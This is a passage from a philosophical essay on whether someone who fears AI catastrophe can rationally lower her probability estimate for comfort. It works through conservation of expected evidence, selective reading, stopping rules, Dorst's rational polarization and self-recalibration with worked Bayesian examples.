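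She faces another problem that the people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model don't have. To calculate that 30% is the best estimate to hold, she has to know that her evidence supports 40%, and as long as she knows that, her estimate is still 40%. The people in the model never compare their optimistic probabilities with the ones their evidence supports. They take the optimistic ones to be correct and update them by Bayes' rule, so they expect no change on average.

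Someone who knew the correct probabilities would expect the optimism to wear off. The planner's safety test would move someone at 40% to 25% after a pass or 55% after a failure. Someone at 30% who agreed with the planner about how the test works would move to about 18% or 44%. By her own probabilities of a pass and a failure, her expected estimate after the test is still 30%, but by the planner's it is about 31%. Over many such tests, the evidence would tend to pull her estimate back toward what it would have been if she had never lowered it. To stay comfortable, she would have to lower it again or avoid the evidence.

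### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James's best examples are of beliefs that change the facts. He says a few highwaymen can rob a whole train because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed the others would resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. James concludes that where "faith in a fact can help create the fact", it can't be wrong to believe something before there is enough evidence for it.

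Such a belief doesn't break the averaging rule, even though the believer plans to become more confident and will be right to. Suppose that a nervous driver has a 40% chance of failing her driving test if she goes in expecting to fail and a 15% chance if she goes in confident, and that she has a reliable way of making herself confident. If she is certain to use it, her chance of failing is 15%, and she should believe that today. If she thinks she is equally likely to use it or forget, her estimate today should be 27.5%, the average of the 15% and 40% estimates she might later hold.

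Kelly borrows an even simpler case from Richard Feldman. If someone offers you money to believe that the lights in your office are on, you can turn them on. Once you are sure you will, you are already sure that they will be on, and your plan is the evidence.

The planner could try the same defence. Being calmer might improve her work and so make the world safer. If so, her credence in catastrophe given that she carries out the plan should already be lower than 40%, and she can justifiably adopt that lower figure. But it won't be 15%, because her change of mood would have to prevent 25 of the 40 catastrophes in her 100 cases. When Gowers thought about what mathematicians might contribute, he considered a reduction of 0.1%, which would bring her from 40% to 39.9%. If her calm removed one chance in a million, her estimate would be 39.9999%.

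Adopting a lower estimate for comfort might not even reduce the risk. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* attributes the danger to too many people believing whatever is pleasant and convenient at the moment. If that is right, the risk would rise if enough people lowered their estimates for comfort, which would help make those estimates wrong.

Trust among a few powerful actors is closer to James's train. A government that expects its rivals to keep an agreement on AI has more reason to keep it too. But that belief is about the rivals, and it lowers the danger only if it leads to an agreement that people keep. The planner can't get the same result by believing that the danger is low.

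In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky rejects self-fulfilling belief even where it would work. He wants to keep questions of fact entirely separate from the consequences of believing the answers. For example, he occasionally gets himself out of bed by picturing himself getting up in a few seconds and letting his body carry it out. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't tell himself that he is more likely to get up than experience suggests. He admits that other people get results by convincing themselves that what they believe will come true, but he thinks they could change the plan directly and leave the prediction alone.

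A nervous driver could use this method before her test by rehearsing a calm start and a careful turn without estimating her chance of failing. If the rehearsal helps, she can lower her estimate afterwards because she is better prepared.

### Acting as though things will turn out well

The planner wants to get on with her life, and she can do much of that without changing her credence. Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean treating a claim as a working assumption for some purpose, whatever one's credence in it. In Michael Bratman's example, someone planning a building project assumes the cost will be at the top of the builder's range, even though he thinks it will probably be lower, because running out of money halfway through would be a disaster. L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out that a lawyer can accept her client's innocence while preparing the defence and privately doubt it.

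Unlike a credence, an acceptance can begin on a chosen date and apply in one part of life but not another. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't limit acceptance, because the probability of guilt that the lawyer assigns doesn't change when she starts work or goes home.

Boaz Barak is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *You will be OK*, he advises young people frightened by AI to do something like lowering their estimate for comfort. He argues that someone who faces a probability X of doom beyond her control should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. He notes that Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War under a real risk of nuclear war.

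Many readers objected to the title, and on January 1, 2026 Barak added an explanation that it meant two things. The first is a prediction that AI will most likely improve life enormously for most people. The second is a "working hypothesis" that people should live day to day as if they will be all right, even though they may not be. Some critics attacked the prediction, saying that AI companies attract optimists and that equally distinguished experts disagree with Barak. The planner could accept all of that criticism and still adopt the working hypothesis while estimating a 40% chance of catastrophe.

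The hypothesis is safe when it leads her to the same choice as her real credence would. Suppose a pension contribution is worth 200 units to her if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is, while spending the money now is worth 100 either way. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, the contribution has an expected value of 120, so she should save. She would also save if she assumed that the world will survive, so she can skip the calculation. At 60%, the contribution's expected value is only 80, so she should spend the money now, but on the same assumption she would still save.

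One commenter argued that unlikely outcomes can deserve attention, since people wear seatbelts and quit smoking to avoid risks far below 50%. Barak agreed that people should take sensible precautions where they have some control. The working hypothesis that all will be well is therefore unsuitable for decisions about the danger itself. If the planner assumes it when deciding whether to support AI safety work, she will conclude that the work is unnecessary.

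### Attention and gut feeling

She can also change how often she thinks about the danger. Someone who read a book about existential risk in bed had trouble sleeping. They slept well again after they stopped reading it, though neither the danger nor their reasons for believing in it had changed.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is wary of this remedy. Its writer asks whether a person who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. But the essay accepts some shifts of attention. Keeping a gratitude journal puts good things alongside the bad ones, whereas drugs and addictive video games crowd the bad ones out. The writer believes the best amount of time to spend thinking about doom is somewhere between none and all of it, and chooses to err on the side of too much. That may suit someone who works on the problem, but the literature graduate,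 who could see nothing to do about it, had good reason to think about it much less.

The planner gets no evidence from looking away, though. If she stops following AI news for a month, her estimate should end the month about where it started, apart from the tiny fall that a quiet month justifies. If it is 25% when she comes back, it fell because her fear faded, and it is no better supported than if she had picked the number herself.

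Gut feelings can differ from credences in either direction. The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term alief for a habitual or innate response that may conflict with what a person believes. Boespflug and Jackson's example is the hesitation people feel before stepping onto a glass floor at the top of a tall building, even when they know it will hold. Conversely, many people who accept the arguments about AI give catastrophe a high probability but still expect, in their guts, that life will go on as usual.

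A calm gut feeling of that kind is weak evidence that the danger is small, since gut feelings are unreliable about events nobody has seen before, but it may be useful. The *Slow Guide* recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of succeeding. Its writer suspects that some people who give their plans a 3% chance keep going because they feel the chance is much higher, and is uneasy about this. I think the unease is justified if the feeling determines which plan they choose, but much less so if it only motivates them to work.

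The planner's distress may come mostly from a feeling that doesn't match her estimate. At 40% she thinks a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but at night she may feel as though catastrophe were certain. Calming that feeling would bring it closer to her estimate. Yudkowsky expects the world to end on its present course, and describes how he stays sane without revising that expectation. He refuses to act out the cliché of a character driven mad by impending doom, reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and simply decides not to go insane. He also avoids telling himself that he will do something stupid when the news gets worse. He doubts that these methods will work for many other people.

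If someone's p(doom) is a gut feeling, as Hinton says his is, becoming calmer can lower it without her noticing. She can guard against this by writing down her estimate and what it is based on, such as the ten percent chance that a laboratory loses control of a system this month and how much that would raise her estimate. When she is sleeping better, she can review the list. If she would still give each item the same weight, her estimate is still 40%, even if it frightens her less.

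## Reading in order to be reassured

Under plan (b), the planner does look for evidence. By the end of the month she will have read a good deal that she can cite, so her 15% will look more respectable than a number she simply picked. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* still rules the plan out. If a person can test a theory but can't set out to confirm it, the planner can't draw up a reading list that she expects to lower her estimate on average. Yudkowsky finds this restful, because the planner may as well stop arranging her evidence and wait for it.

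Yet people do reassure themselves by reading, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought the method could be sound. He suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, quotes this advice and argues that it fails for a reader who stays aware that she is reading selectively.

### Five articles

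The planner's month is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe. At 40%, her odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Each piece of evidence multiplies her odds by a ratio, the probability that she would see it if catastrophe is coming divided by the probability that she would see it if not.

Suppose an article about AI risk, picked at random, has a 48% chance of being reassuring if catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. A reassuring article then multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 0.8. The first lowers her estimate from 40% to 35%, and the next four lower it to 30%, 25%, 21% and 18%. A sixth would lower it to just under 15%.

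She picked the five reassuring articles by their titles, or because a calm friend recommended them. Thousands of people write about AI, so she knew before she started that she could find five such articles whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Finding them was practically certain eitherway, so the likelihood ratio is about one and her estimate should still be about 40%. If she had picked the articles at random, five reassuring ones in a row would have been good news, because this would happen about 8% of the time in a safe world and only 2.5% of the time in one headed for catastrophe.

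This can happen even if everything in the articles is true. Her mistake is to treat them as a fair sample. A randomly chosen article would have had a 45% chance of being alarming, and an alarming one would have raised her estimate to 46%. Her method of choosing excluded the alarming articles, so it removed the rises that would have balanced the falls.

### Counting the search as evidence

The remedy is to conditionalize on having come across the evidence, including how she came across it, and not only on what it says. If E is a reassuring article, the averaging rule becomes

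P(H) = P(H | she finds E) × P(she finds E) + P(H | she doesn't find E) × P(she doesn't find E)

The possibility that balances finding a reassuring article is therefore failing to find one. She doesn't have to come across an alarming one.

Suppose the planner sets a higher standard and looks for five reassuring articles by people who plainly understand the technology. She thinks she has a 95% chance of finding them if the world is safe and an 80% chance if it isn't. Overall, she has an 89% chance of finding them, which should lower her estimate slightly, to 36%, and an 11% chance of failing, which should raise it sharply, to 73%.

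The literature graduate who spent a month looking for one comforting article was in the second position. How much her failure should have worried her depends on why she failed. If frightened people do most of the writing about extinction, she could easily have found nothing comforting even in a safe world.

Salow's example of a jury shows how to listen to someone who argues only one side. The prosecution has just finished a fairly compelling case. A juror should still keep an open mind, because she knew the prosecutor would present only the incriminating facts, and those facts were no more compelling than she would expect from a one-sided advocate. Someone who didn't know what a prosecutor does might reasonably have become more confident of guilt after hearing the same case.

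A reader can treat articles in the same way. She asks how good a case she would expect a determined optimist to make, then adjusts her estimate by how much better or worse the actual case is. Salow applies this to choosing between a creationist book and a biology textbook. If a reader expects the creationist book to list facts that evolutionary theory has trouble explaining, her present confidence in evolution should already allow for such facts. If the listed facts are easier to explain than she expected, the book should make her more confident in evolution. Likewise, a weak article from the most respected optimist she knows of should raise her estimate of catastrophe, however soothing its tone.

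This is hard to do precisely because the quality of a one-sided case depends on the writer's talent and luck as well as on the truth. Even an unexpectedly good case may therefore justify only a small change in the estimate.

A motivated search still has some value. Suppose an alarming paper rests on a theorem, and the planner spends a weekend looking for a mistake in the proof because she wants it to be wrong. If she finds that it divides by zero, the proof fails whatever her motives were. Likewise, a valid proof is still valid if the mathematician tried only to prove the conjecture and never to refute it. Her motives matter more if she finds nothing, because the proof has then survived a determined search for errors and she should take it more seriously. They also matter when she weighs all her evidence, because she never checked the reassuring papers as thoroughly. Most articles can't be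 checked as fully as a proof, but the more of an argument she can check for herself, the less it matters why she chose to read it.

She might try asking somebody else to do the selecting. Salow imagines a loyal friend who knows whether you are popular, and points out that it is useless to ask him to tell you only if you are. Suppose the planner asks her husband to tell her the result of the safety test only if the system passes. Hearing of a pass would lower her estimate to 25%, as before. But if the day of the result goes by and he doesn't mention it, she should raise her estimate to 55%, just as if he had told her the system failed.

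Salow limits his claim to what a person's evidence supports, and allows that she can bias her beliefs in other ways. She could print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans. She could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, if she expects to forget asking. Salow suspects that Parfit's method often does change beliefs, because people tend to ignore how someone selected the facts they see. So the planner may well reach 18%, but by making a mistake she can foresee.

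### Stopping when it feels better

The planner also intends to stop reading as soon as she feels reassured. If she weighs each article correctly, this isn't a second way of cheating, though it looks like one.

Each of the two safety tests from earlier is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate by 15 points. Suppose she will be comfortable at 25% or below.

| Final estimate | Chance if she always hears both results | Chance if she stops once she is comfortable |
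| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

She doubles her chance of ending the month comfortable, from 25% to 50%, by stopping early. Her average final estimate stays the same because she gives up her chance of reaching 10%. Kelly made a similar point about someone who wants only to have strong support for a claim and stops inquiring as soon as he has it. Salow agrees that such a person improves his chances of getting what he wants, and considers the inquiry unbiased.

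Stopping when she is comfortable does make her less accurate on average. She expects to assign the truth a probability of 61% on average if she hears both results, and 58.75% if she stops when comfortable. The 25% is still an honest estimate when she reaches it, but it is based on one test instead of two.

A stopping rule can seem to guarantee evidence for a hypothesis without doing so. Salow considers a coin that is either fair or biased toward heads, which you toss until heads outnumber tails. That is bound to happen eventually. Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the first toss is heads, you stop, and your odds on bias rise by a fifth. But if you stop after 99 tosses, you have 50 heads and 49 tails, which is about six times as likely with a fair coin. Stopping after 11 or more tosses always counts against bias. Stopping sooner is more common, but favors bias only slightly.

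People distrust early stopping mostly because of its effect on classical significance tests. A researcher who repeats such a test after every new subject and stops at the first "significant" result will eventually get one, even if there is no real effect. Bayesian estimates don't have this weakness. An earlier section showed that the planner's chance of being at 15% or lower on one particular date is at most about 71%. She might hope to beat that limit by reading every day and stopping as soon as her estimate reaches 15%.

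Suppose she does this and stops reading once she reaches 15%. She will then be at 15% or lower on the last day if and only if she reached it at some point. The earlier limit applies to her chance of being there on the last day, so it also applies to her chance of ever getting there, however long she reads. This is a form of Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

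She can reach the limit exactly if she is stubborn enough. Suppose she reads until her estimate is either exactly 15% or 100%, and she is sure to reach one or the other. She then ends at 15% about 71% of the time and becomes certain of catastrophe the other 29%, which keeps the average at 40%. A planner who says "I'll keep going until I feel better" has usually not considered the possibility of ending up certain of catastrophe.

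She could expect a lower estimate if she could stop at the calmest moment of the month. In the example with two tests, her lowest estimate along the way is 10% or 25% with probability 1/4 each, and 40% with probability 1/2, which averages about 29%. But she can't recognize that moment when it comes, because at 25% after the first test she doesn't know whether the second will take her down to 10% or back up to 40%. Probabilists call a moment a "stopping time" only if a person can identify it from what she has learned so far. *Stopping to reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016) examines Reflection when the later time is not a stopping time for the person concerned. "When I am calmest" is not a stopping time for the planner, so she can expect a lower estimate at that moment without having to lower her estimate today.

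### Foregone conclusions

The same three researchers had asked in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) whether a Bayesian could get round the rule by designing an experiment that is certain to raise her probability for a hypothesis. A companion paper, *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, covers when she can be certain of lowering it, which is what the planner wants to do. Under ordinary assumptions she can't do either.

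Countable additivity is the assumption that matters most. It requires that when infinitely many separate possibilities can be listed one after another, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Suppose we drop this assumption, and a machine will show the planner a whole number. If the world is safe, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If catastrophe is coming, every number is equally likely, so each has probability zero. Any number she sees therefore had some chance of appearing in a safe world and none in a doomed one. She knows before looking that her estimate of catastrophe will fall from 40% to zero.

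Countable additivity rules out the second half of that setup, because the probabilities of everything the machine could show must add up to one, and an infinite list of zeros adds up to zero. Some probability theorists don't assume countable additivity, but dropping it wouldn't help the planner, because she will read a finite number of articles and the three-line proof covers that case.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, reaches a parallel result. In its example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict at 50%. The prosecutor can choose any investigation, but he must report its result truthfully and the judge knows how it works. To get the most convictions, he should choose one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. The result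 is then incriminating 60% of the time, and when it is, the judge's belief in guilt rises to exactly 50%. The other 40% of the time, it clears the defendant completely. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, but her average belief in guilt is still 30%.

An AI company that wanted the planner at 15% could do the same with a safety audit that always came out clean in a safe world and about 26% of the time in a doomed one. She would then see a clean audit 71% of the time, and it would bring her estimate to 15%. The company can't get her to 15% more often than that if she knows how the audit works, and neither can she by choosing her own reading.

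### A wall, a lamp and a clock

All of this assumes that the planner can tell what she has learned. Philosophers called externalists deny that people always can. On one such view, when someone looks at a red wall in good light, her evidence includes the fact that the wall is red. When someone looks at a white wall under a red lamp, she has only the fact that it looks red, and she can't tell that she has less evidence.

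Salow shows what follows if this is right. In his version a person wants to believe that he is popular, but the trick would suit the planner equally well. Suppose she has a friend who somehow knows how things will turn out. She asks him to paint a white wall red if the world is safe, and to shine a red lamp on it if catastrophe is coming. Then she looks. In a safe world she sees a red wall, learns that it is red and drops to zero. In a doomed world she learns nothing and stays at 40%. Her expected estimate is

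0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 40% = 16%

She has almost reached her target by looking at a wall that she knew would look red.

A second scheme uses a clock whose hand she can read only to within a minute. The friend sets it to 53 minutes if the world is safe, and tosses a coin between 52 and 54 if it isn't. In a safe world, she can't rule out any of the three settings, so she stays at 40%. In a doomed world with the hand at 52, she can rule out 54, which removes 20 of the 40 catastrophic cases among her 100 and lowers her estimate to 20/80, or 25%. If she uses the wall and the clock together, she will end at zero or 25%, and the evidence supports a lower estimate in either world.

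Nobody would take comfort from this, and Salow concludes that the externalist description of the evidence must be wrong. He defends what he calls the access principle, that a person's evidence always settles what is and isn't part of it. He proves that if the principle holds, nobody can deliberately bias an inquiry, under some idealizations such as no forgetting and no doubt about what each piece of evidence supports. He also shows how to turn any failure of the principle into a scheme like the wall.

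He admits that the conclusion is radical, because people can be wrong about almost anything, including whether they really saw what they think they saw, and it seems harsh to call every such error irrational. He expects some readers to reject it, keep the failures of access and accept that people can bias their inquiries.

### Haley's word search

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) does more or less that, with puzzles instead of walls. He asks why people can predict their own political drift. He went to a liberal university while his friend Dan stayed in a conservative town, and both could have foreseen where they would end up on gun control. By the averaging rule, at least one of them was irrational. Dorst thinks both may have been rational, because much of their evidence was ambiguous, meaning a reasonable person would be unsure how to respond to it.

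In his main example, a woman called Haley has seven seconds to decide whether some letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. They can if a fair coin landed heads and can't if it landed tails, so she starts at 50%. If there is a word, she has an even chance of finding it. On the usual account, she has a 1/4 chance of finding a word and going to 100%, and a 3/4 chance of finding none and going to 1/3, which averages to 50%.

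Dorst thinks this leaves something out. Haley knows what to think when she finds a word, but when she doesn't, she wonders whether she is missing something obvious, and sometimes she is. He supposes that the letters look subtly "word-like" whenever there is a word, and that a rational Haley responds to this without being sure she has noticed it.

| What happens | Probability | Haley's new credence in a word, usual account | Haley's new credence in a word, Dorst's account |
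| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On Dorst's account, Haley can expect her rational credence to rise by eight points. She would be foolish to refuse the search, because the credences in his column are never further from the truth than those in the usual column and are sometimes closer. Dorst counts a change of opinion as rational if the person now expects her later opinion to serve her at least as well as her current one in every decision. He proves that this standard implies the averaging rule if people can always be sure what it is rational for them to think, and that it doesn't have to imply the rule otherwise.

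Dorst also ran an experiment in which half the participants saw a completable string when a coin landed heads, and the other half saw one when it landed tails. After four searches, the first group's average confidence in heads was 57.7% and the second group's was 36.3%. Other participants drew marbles from urns, which gave them evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous, and their confidence diverged much less. The result shows that Dorst could predict which way people's confidence would move. As he says, it doesn't show that they could have predicted this themselves, and it leaves open whether they were right to change their confidence as they did.

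*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence isn't ambiguous. Either Haley gets a feeling that the string is word-like or she doesn't, and before the search she can say how likely that feeling is with a word and without one. Suppose that, when she finds nothing, she gets the feeling two times in three if there is a word and one time in three if there isn't. She should then go to 50% with the feeling and to 20% without it, which brings her average back to 50%. The reply also objects that in Dorst's model being word-like is the same thing as there being a word, so if Haley responds to it perfectly, she is responding to the answer. It accepts that real people will drift, because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities, but treats the drift as a sign that their reasoning is imperfect.

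Dorst anticipates part of this. He argues that a person can be humble without knowing that she is, and Haley can likewise respond to a signal without being certain that she received it. The two sides disagree about whether a mind can do that reliably and still be unable to take its own response into account. The reply seems stronger when the signal is a feeling Haley can notice than when it affects her opinion without her noticing anything.

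A commenter on the reply tried to turn Haley's forecast into a sure profit. He took her expected later credence in heads to be 52%. He would buy from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and, for 48 cents, the right to receive a matching ticket on tails after the search. Together these would give him a certain dollar for 98 cents. But Haley can refuse the second sale, since she now thinks the tails ticket is worth 50 cents. If he instead waits and pays whatever she asks after the search, his profit is no longer certain. On Dorst's figures, he pays about $1.17 for his dollar whenever there is no word. Still, by Haley's own reckoning he pays about 92 cents on average, and it is odd that she can foresee this and does nothing about it.

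### Whether this would excuse the planner

If Dorst is right, the planner has a better defence than Parfit's. Looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word. If she finds a flaw, she knows the argument has one, and if she doesn't, she may reasonably suspect that she missed it. Someone who searches alarming reports for flaws can therefore expect to become somewhat calmer. Kelly had argued that such selective scrutiny is reasonable only for people who don't realize they are doing it, since anyone who knows that she searched only one side shouldn't be surprised to find flaws only there. Dorst argues that it can be reasonable even for people who do realize it. He also suggests that a practical motive for choosing which report to examine needn't undermine the reasoning, because examining either one would make her more accurate.

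Reassurance from other people might work in a similar way. In a newspaper article, Dorst imagines comforting a friend after a job interview. He reminds the friend how excited the interviewers were, and explains that the one who looked unhappy is always grumpy. This makes the good sign clear and the bad sign ambiguous, so the friend can be expected to cheer up. A skilful optimist could present a month's AI news to the planner in the same way.

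The excuse justifies a much smaller drop than she wants, though. Suppose an alarming report has an even chance of containing a serious flaw, and that her estimate of catastrophe would be 30% if she knew it did and 50% if she knew it didn't. If her search works as Haley's does, her expected confidence in a flaw rises from 50% to 58%, and her expected estimate falls from 40% to 38.3%. Nothing she discovers about that report can lower her estimate below 30%.

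Dorst also doesn't present one-sided reading as good practice. In one of his examples, a person decides to read only the most dire reports on climate change and expects her forecast of extreme weather to rise. He calls this a familiar failure of Reflection, the kind that makes people try to keep their news balanced. Plan (b) is the same policy with cheerful reports. In a 2019 essay for Phenomenal World, he wrote that he couldn't establish that the way people actually search for confirming arguments is rational, only that it could be.

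The 71% limit also holds under Dorst's full standard. Under that standard, if Haley gives a chance s to being at least t confident of something later, she must already be at least s × t confident of it. A catastrophe estimate of 15% or lower means at least 85% confidence in safety. The planner is 60% confident of safety now, so the chance she gives to reaching that estimate can be at most 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%.

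Dorst has to relax the standard to allow more than that. He imagines Haley doing a long series of searches and forgetting each string afterwards, while remembering the opinion she formed. The looser standard requires only that she expect each step to improve her opinions about how the coins landed and how her searches went. She can then start out about 50% confident that most of the coins came up heads and still be nearly certain that the whole series will leave her very confident of it. Dorst calls this a tragedy, since every step looks like progress when she takes it. He accepts that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she examined both sides evenly. The planner is in a similar position, because she is choosing a policy for a month before she has read the first article.

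## Correcting an estimate one already believes is too high

Under plan (c), the planner suspects that panic produced her 40% estimate, so she reviews the evidence she already has, without reading anything new, and expects to arrive at 15%. Of her three plans, this one is the most likely to escape the objection that she should already hold any estimate she knows she will reach. The averaging rule applies to someone whose credences are consistent with one another, and her 40% may never have been consistent with her other beliefs.

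### Numbers that were never credences

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, imagines a woman being pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. The questioner objects that the second number is ten billion times the first, so she should have thought there was at most one chance in ten billion that she would ever say it. Carlsmith finds this objection silly, because she gave the first number only to end the conversation and had no expectations about what she would say next.

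He doesn't think p(doom) is as silly a subject as the potato, but people can produce a p(doom) in much the same way. The planner's 40% may have been her real credence, as it was if catastrophe and a red marble would have surprised her equally that night. Even so, it may conflict with other things she believes. Suppose someone asks her about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and she gives a 50% chance that anyone will build an AI capable of overpowering humanity before 2100, a 40% chance that people will lose control of it if they do, and a 50% chance that they will never regain control if they lose it. Multiplying these figures gives 10%. She may have held all four opinions for months without noticing the conflict.

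At least one of them has to change, but it doesn't have to be the 40%, because her three steps may leave out other routes to catastrophe.

Standard probability theory doesn't describe people who overlook such things, because it requires them to be certain of every logical truth and never less confident of a claim than of something that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

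I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950. He later used the word "dynamic" for probabilities that change through thought alone, as a chess player's do while she studies a position. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a remedy. Dutch book arguments usually involve bets that lose in every logically possible case. Hacking proposed using the cases that a person hasn't yet ruled out, even if some are logically impossible. A student halfway through a truth table can reasonably be unsure of a formula that is in fact a logical truth. Completing each row lets her rule something out, as an observation would.

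Scientists also learn this way. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over fifty years. The calculation gave him good reason to become more confident in the theory, even though he had no new observations. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience*, an essay by the philosopher Daniel Garber, treats conditionalization as sufficient but not necessary for a rational change of belief.

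The theorem therefore doesn't require the planner to keep her estimate of 40%. If she finds a mistake in the reasoning behind it, she can drop it without waiting for new evidence about AI. But finding the mistake doesn't by itself justify an estimate of 15%. She still has to work out what the new estimate should be.

### A correction in the alarming direction

Carlsmith had to correct an estimate of his own that was too low. In a 2021 report on the danger from power-seeking AI, he put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, so his figures implied that if he saw machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right. When he thought about actually facing such machines, he realized that he would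 be much more frightened than that. Soon after the report came out, he more than doubled his estimate.

The limit on large rises implies that in 2021 he should have thought his estimate was at most 50% likely to double. He says enough worrying evidence may have arrived since then to justify the change, but he may also have just been wrong, in which case he thinks it best to "just say oops". He warns against keeping a new estimate close to an old one to look consistent, and gives the same advice to people who were nearly certain of doom and later see signs of hope.

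The planner can also take this advice and revise her 40%. But Carlsmith changed his estimate because he had seen the problem with it, whereas she says she will see the problem with hers in a month. If she is sure of that, she already sees the problem and should correct her estimate now, and even a suspicion should change it by some amount.

### Counting the suspicion now

The size of the correction depends on what exactly she suspects. Her estimate of 40% corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. If she has good grounds for being sure that panic doubled her odds, the correct odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. She can work this out without waiting for a free afternoon, so she should already give 25% as her estimate to anyone who asks.

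To get to 15% in the same way, she would have to be sure that panic had multiplied her odds by about 3.8. If she believes only that it doubled them, that justifies lowering her estimate from 40% to 25%, and she needs another reason for the last ten points.

She probably isn't sure of any particular figure. Suppose she gives even chances to two possibilities, that panic multiplied her odds by four and that it had no effect. In the first case her evidence supports odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%, and in the second it supports 40%. Her considered credence today is the average:

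0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 40% = 27%

The recheck is equally likely to lower her estimate to 14% or return it to the old 40% she was hoping to escape. These two outcomes balance, so on average she should expect her estimate to stay where it is.

| Chance she gives to a fourfold inflation | Her considered credence today | If the recheck finds the inflation | If it finds none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 34% | 14% | 40% |
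| 50% | 27% | 14% | 40% |
| 75% | 21% | 14% | 40% |
| 90% | 17% | 14% | 40% |

A strong suspicion still lets her predict the direction of the change. In the last row, the recheck has a 90% chance of lowering her estimate, but by less than three points, because she has already made most of the reduction.

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, gives a general rule for corrections like these. Suppose a person gives a claim a credence of x, and learns that claims of that kind to which she gives x come true with frequency y. Her corrected credence should be y:

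P(H | I give H credence x, and such claims come true with frequency y) = y

A weather forecaster who learns that it rains on only 25% of the days when she forecasts a 40% chance should start forecasting 25% on those days. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends this rule to people who are uncertain how reliable they are, as the planner is when she averages 14% and 40%. One application is to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. A pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that she may be short of oxygen, should become less confident in her answer right away, without waiting to land and repeat the calculation.

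The planner will find the rule harder to apply than a forecaster would, because nobody has a list of past AI catastrophes to compare her estimates with. She has to guess y from her record on other questions or from what she knows about herself.

Such a guess can be hard to make even when the suspicion is clearly reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who saw a murder at close range and is confident that the killer is number three in the line-up. The witness then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. This seems a good reason to doubt the identification, but it also seems wrong to ignore the evidence of having seen the person up close. According to the entry, it isn't obvious what general rule would settle the conflict.

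Some philosophers resolve such conflicts by counting only one of the two kinds of evidence. *Respecting All The Evidence* argues that this has serious drawbacks and is unnecessary, and that a person should consider both her original evidence and what she has learned about how well she judged it. If the planner ignored her panic, she would be like a pilot who trusts her calculations even at altitudes where thin air can impair her reasoning. But she would lose whatever was right in the arguments she came across while frightened if she threw them all out.

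She must also be careful to count the suspicion only once. Suppose that on Monday she decides panic has probably doubled her odds, and lowers her estimate from 40% to 25%. On Tuesday she has the same thought and lowers it to 14%. Repeating this daily, she reaches 4% by Thursday, although she has learned nothing since Monday. Her suspicion was about the original 40%, and she corrected for it on Monday. To make a second cut, she would need a reason to think the 25% was inflated too. Roush sets out a principled way to know when to stop second-guessing oneself, which the planner will need if she tends to doubt only the numbers that frighten her.

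### Adopting an answer before doing the work

She can't know the result of thinking she hasn't done, but she can estimate it, and she can often improve the estimate before doing the work.

Someone who has to multiply 347 by 29 in her head might round the numbers to 350 and 30 and say "about 10,500". She knows this is too high because she rounded both numbers up, even though she doesn't know that the exact answer is 10,063. She could immediately lower her estimate to "a little over 10,000". It would be odd for her to keep saying 10,500 just because she hadn't yet done the exact multiplication.

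The planner can likewise adopt the average of the results she thinks her recheck might give, even if that average, like the 24-minute bus trip, isn't one of the possible results.

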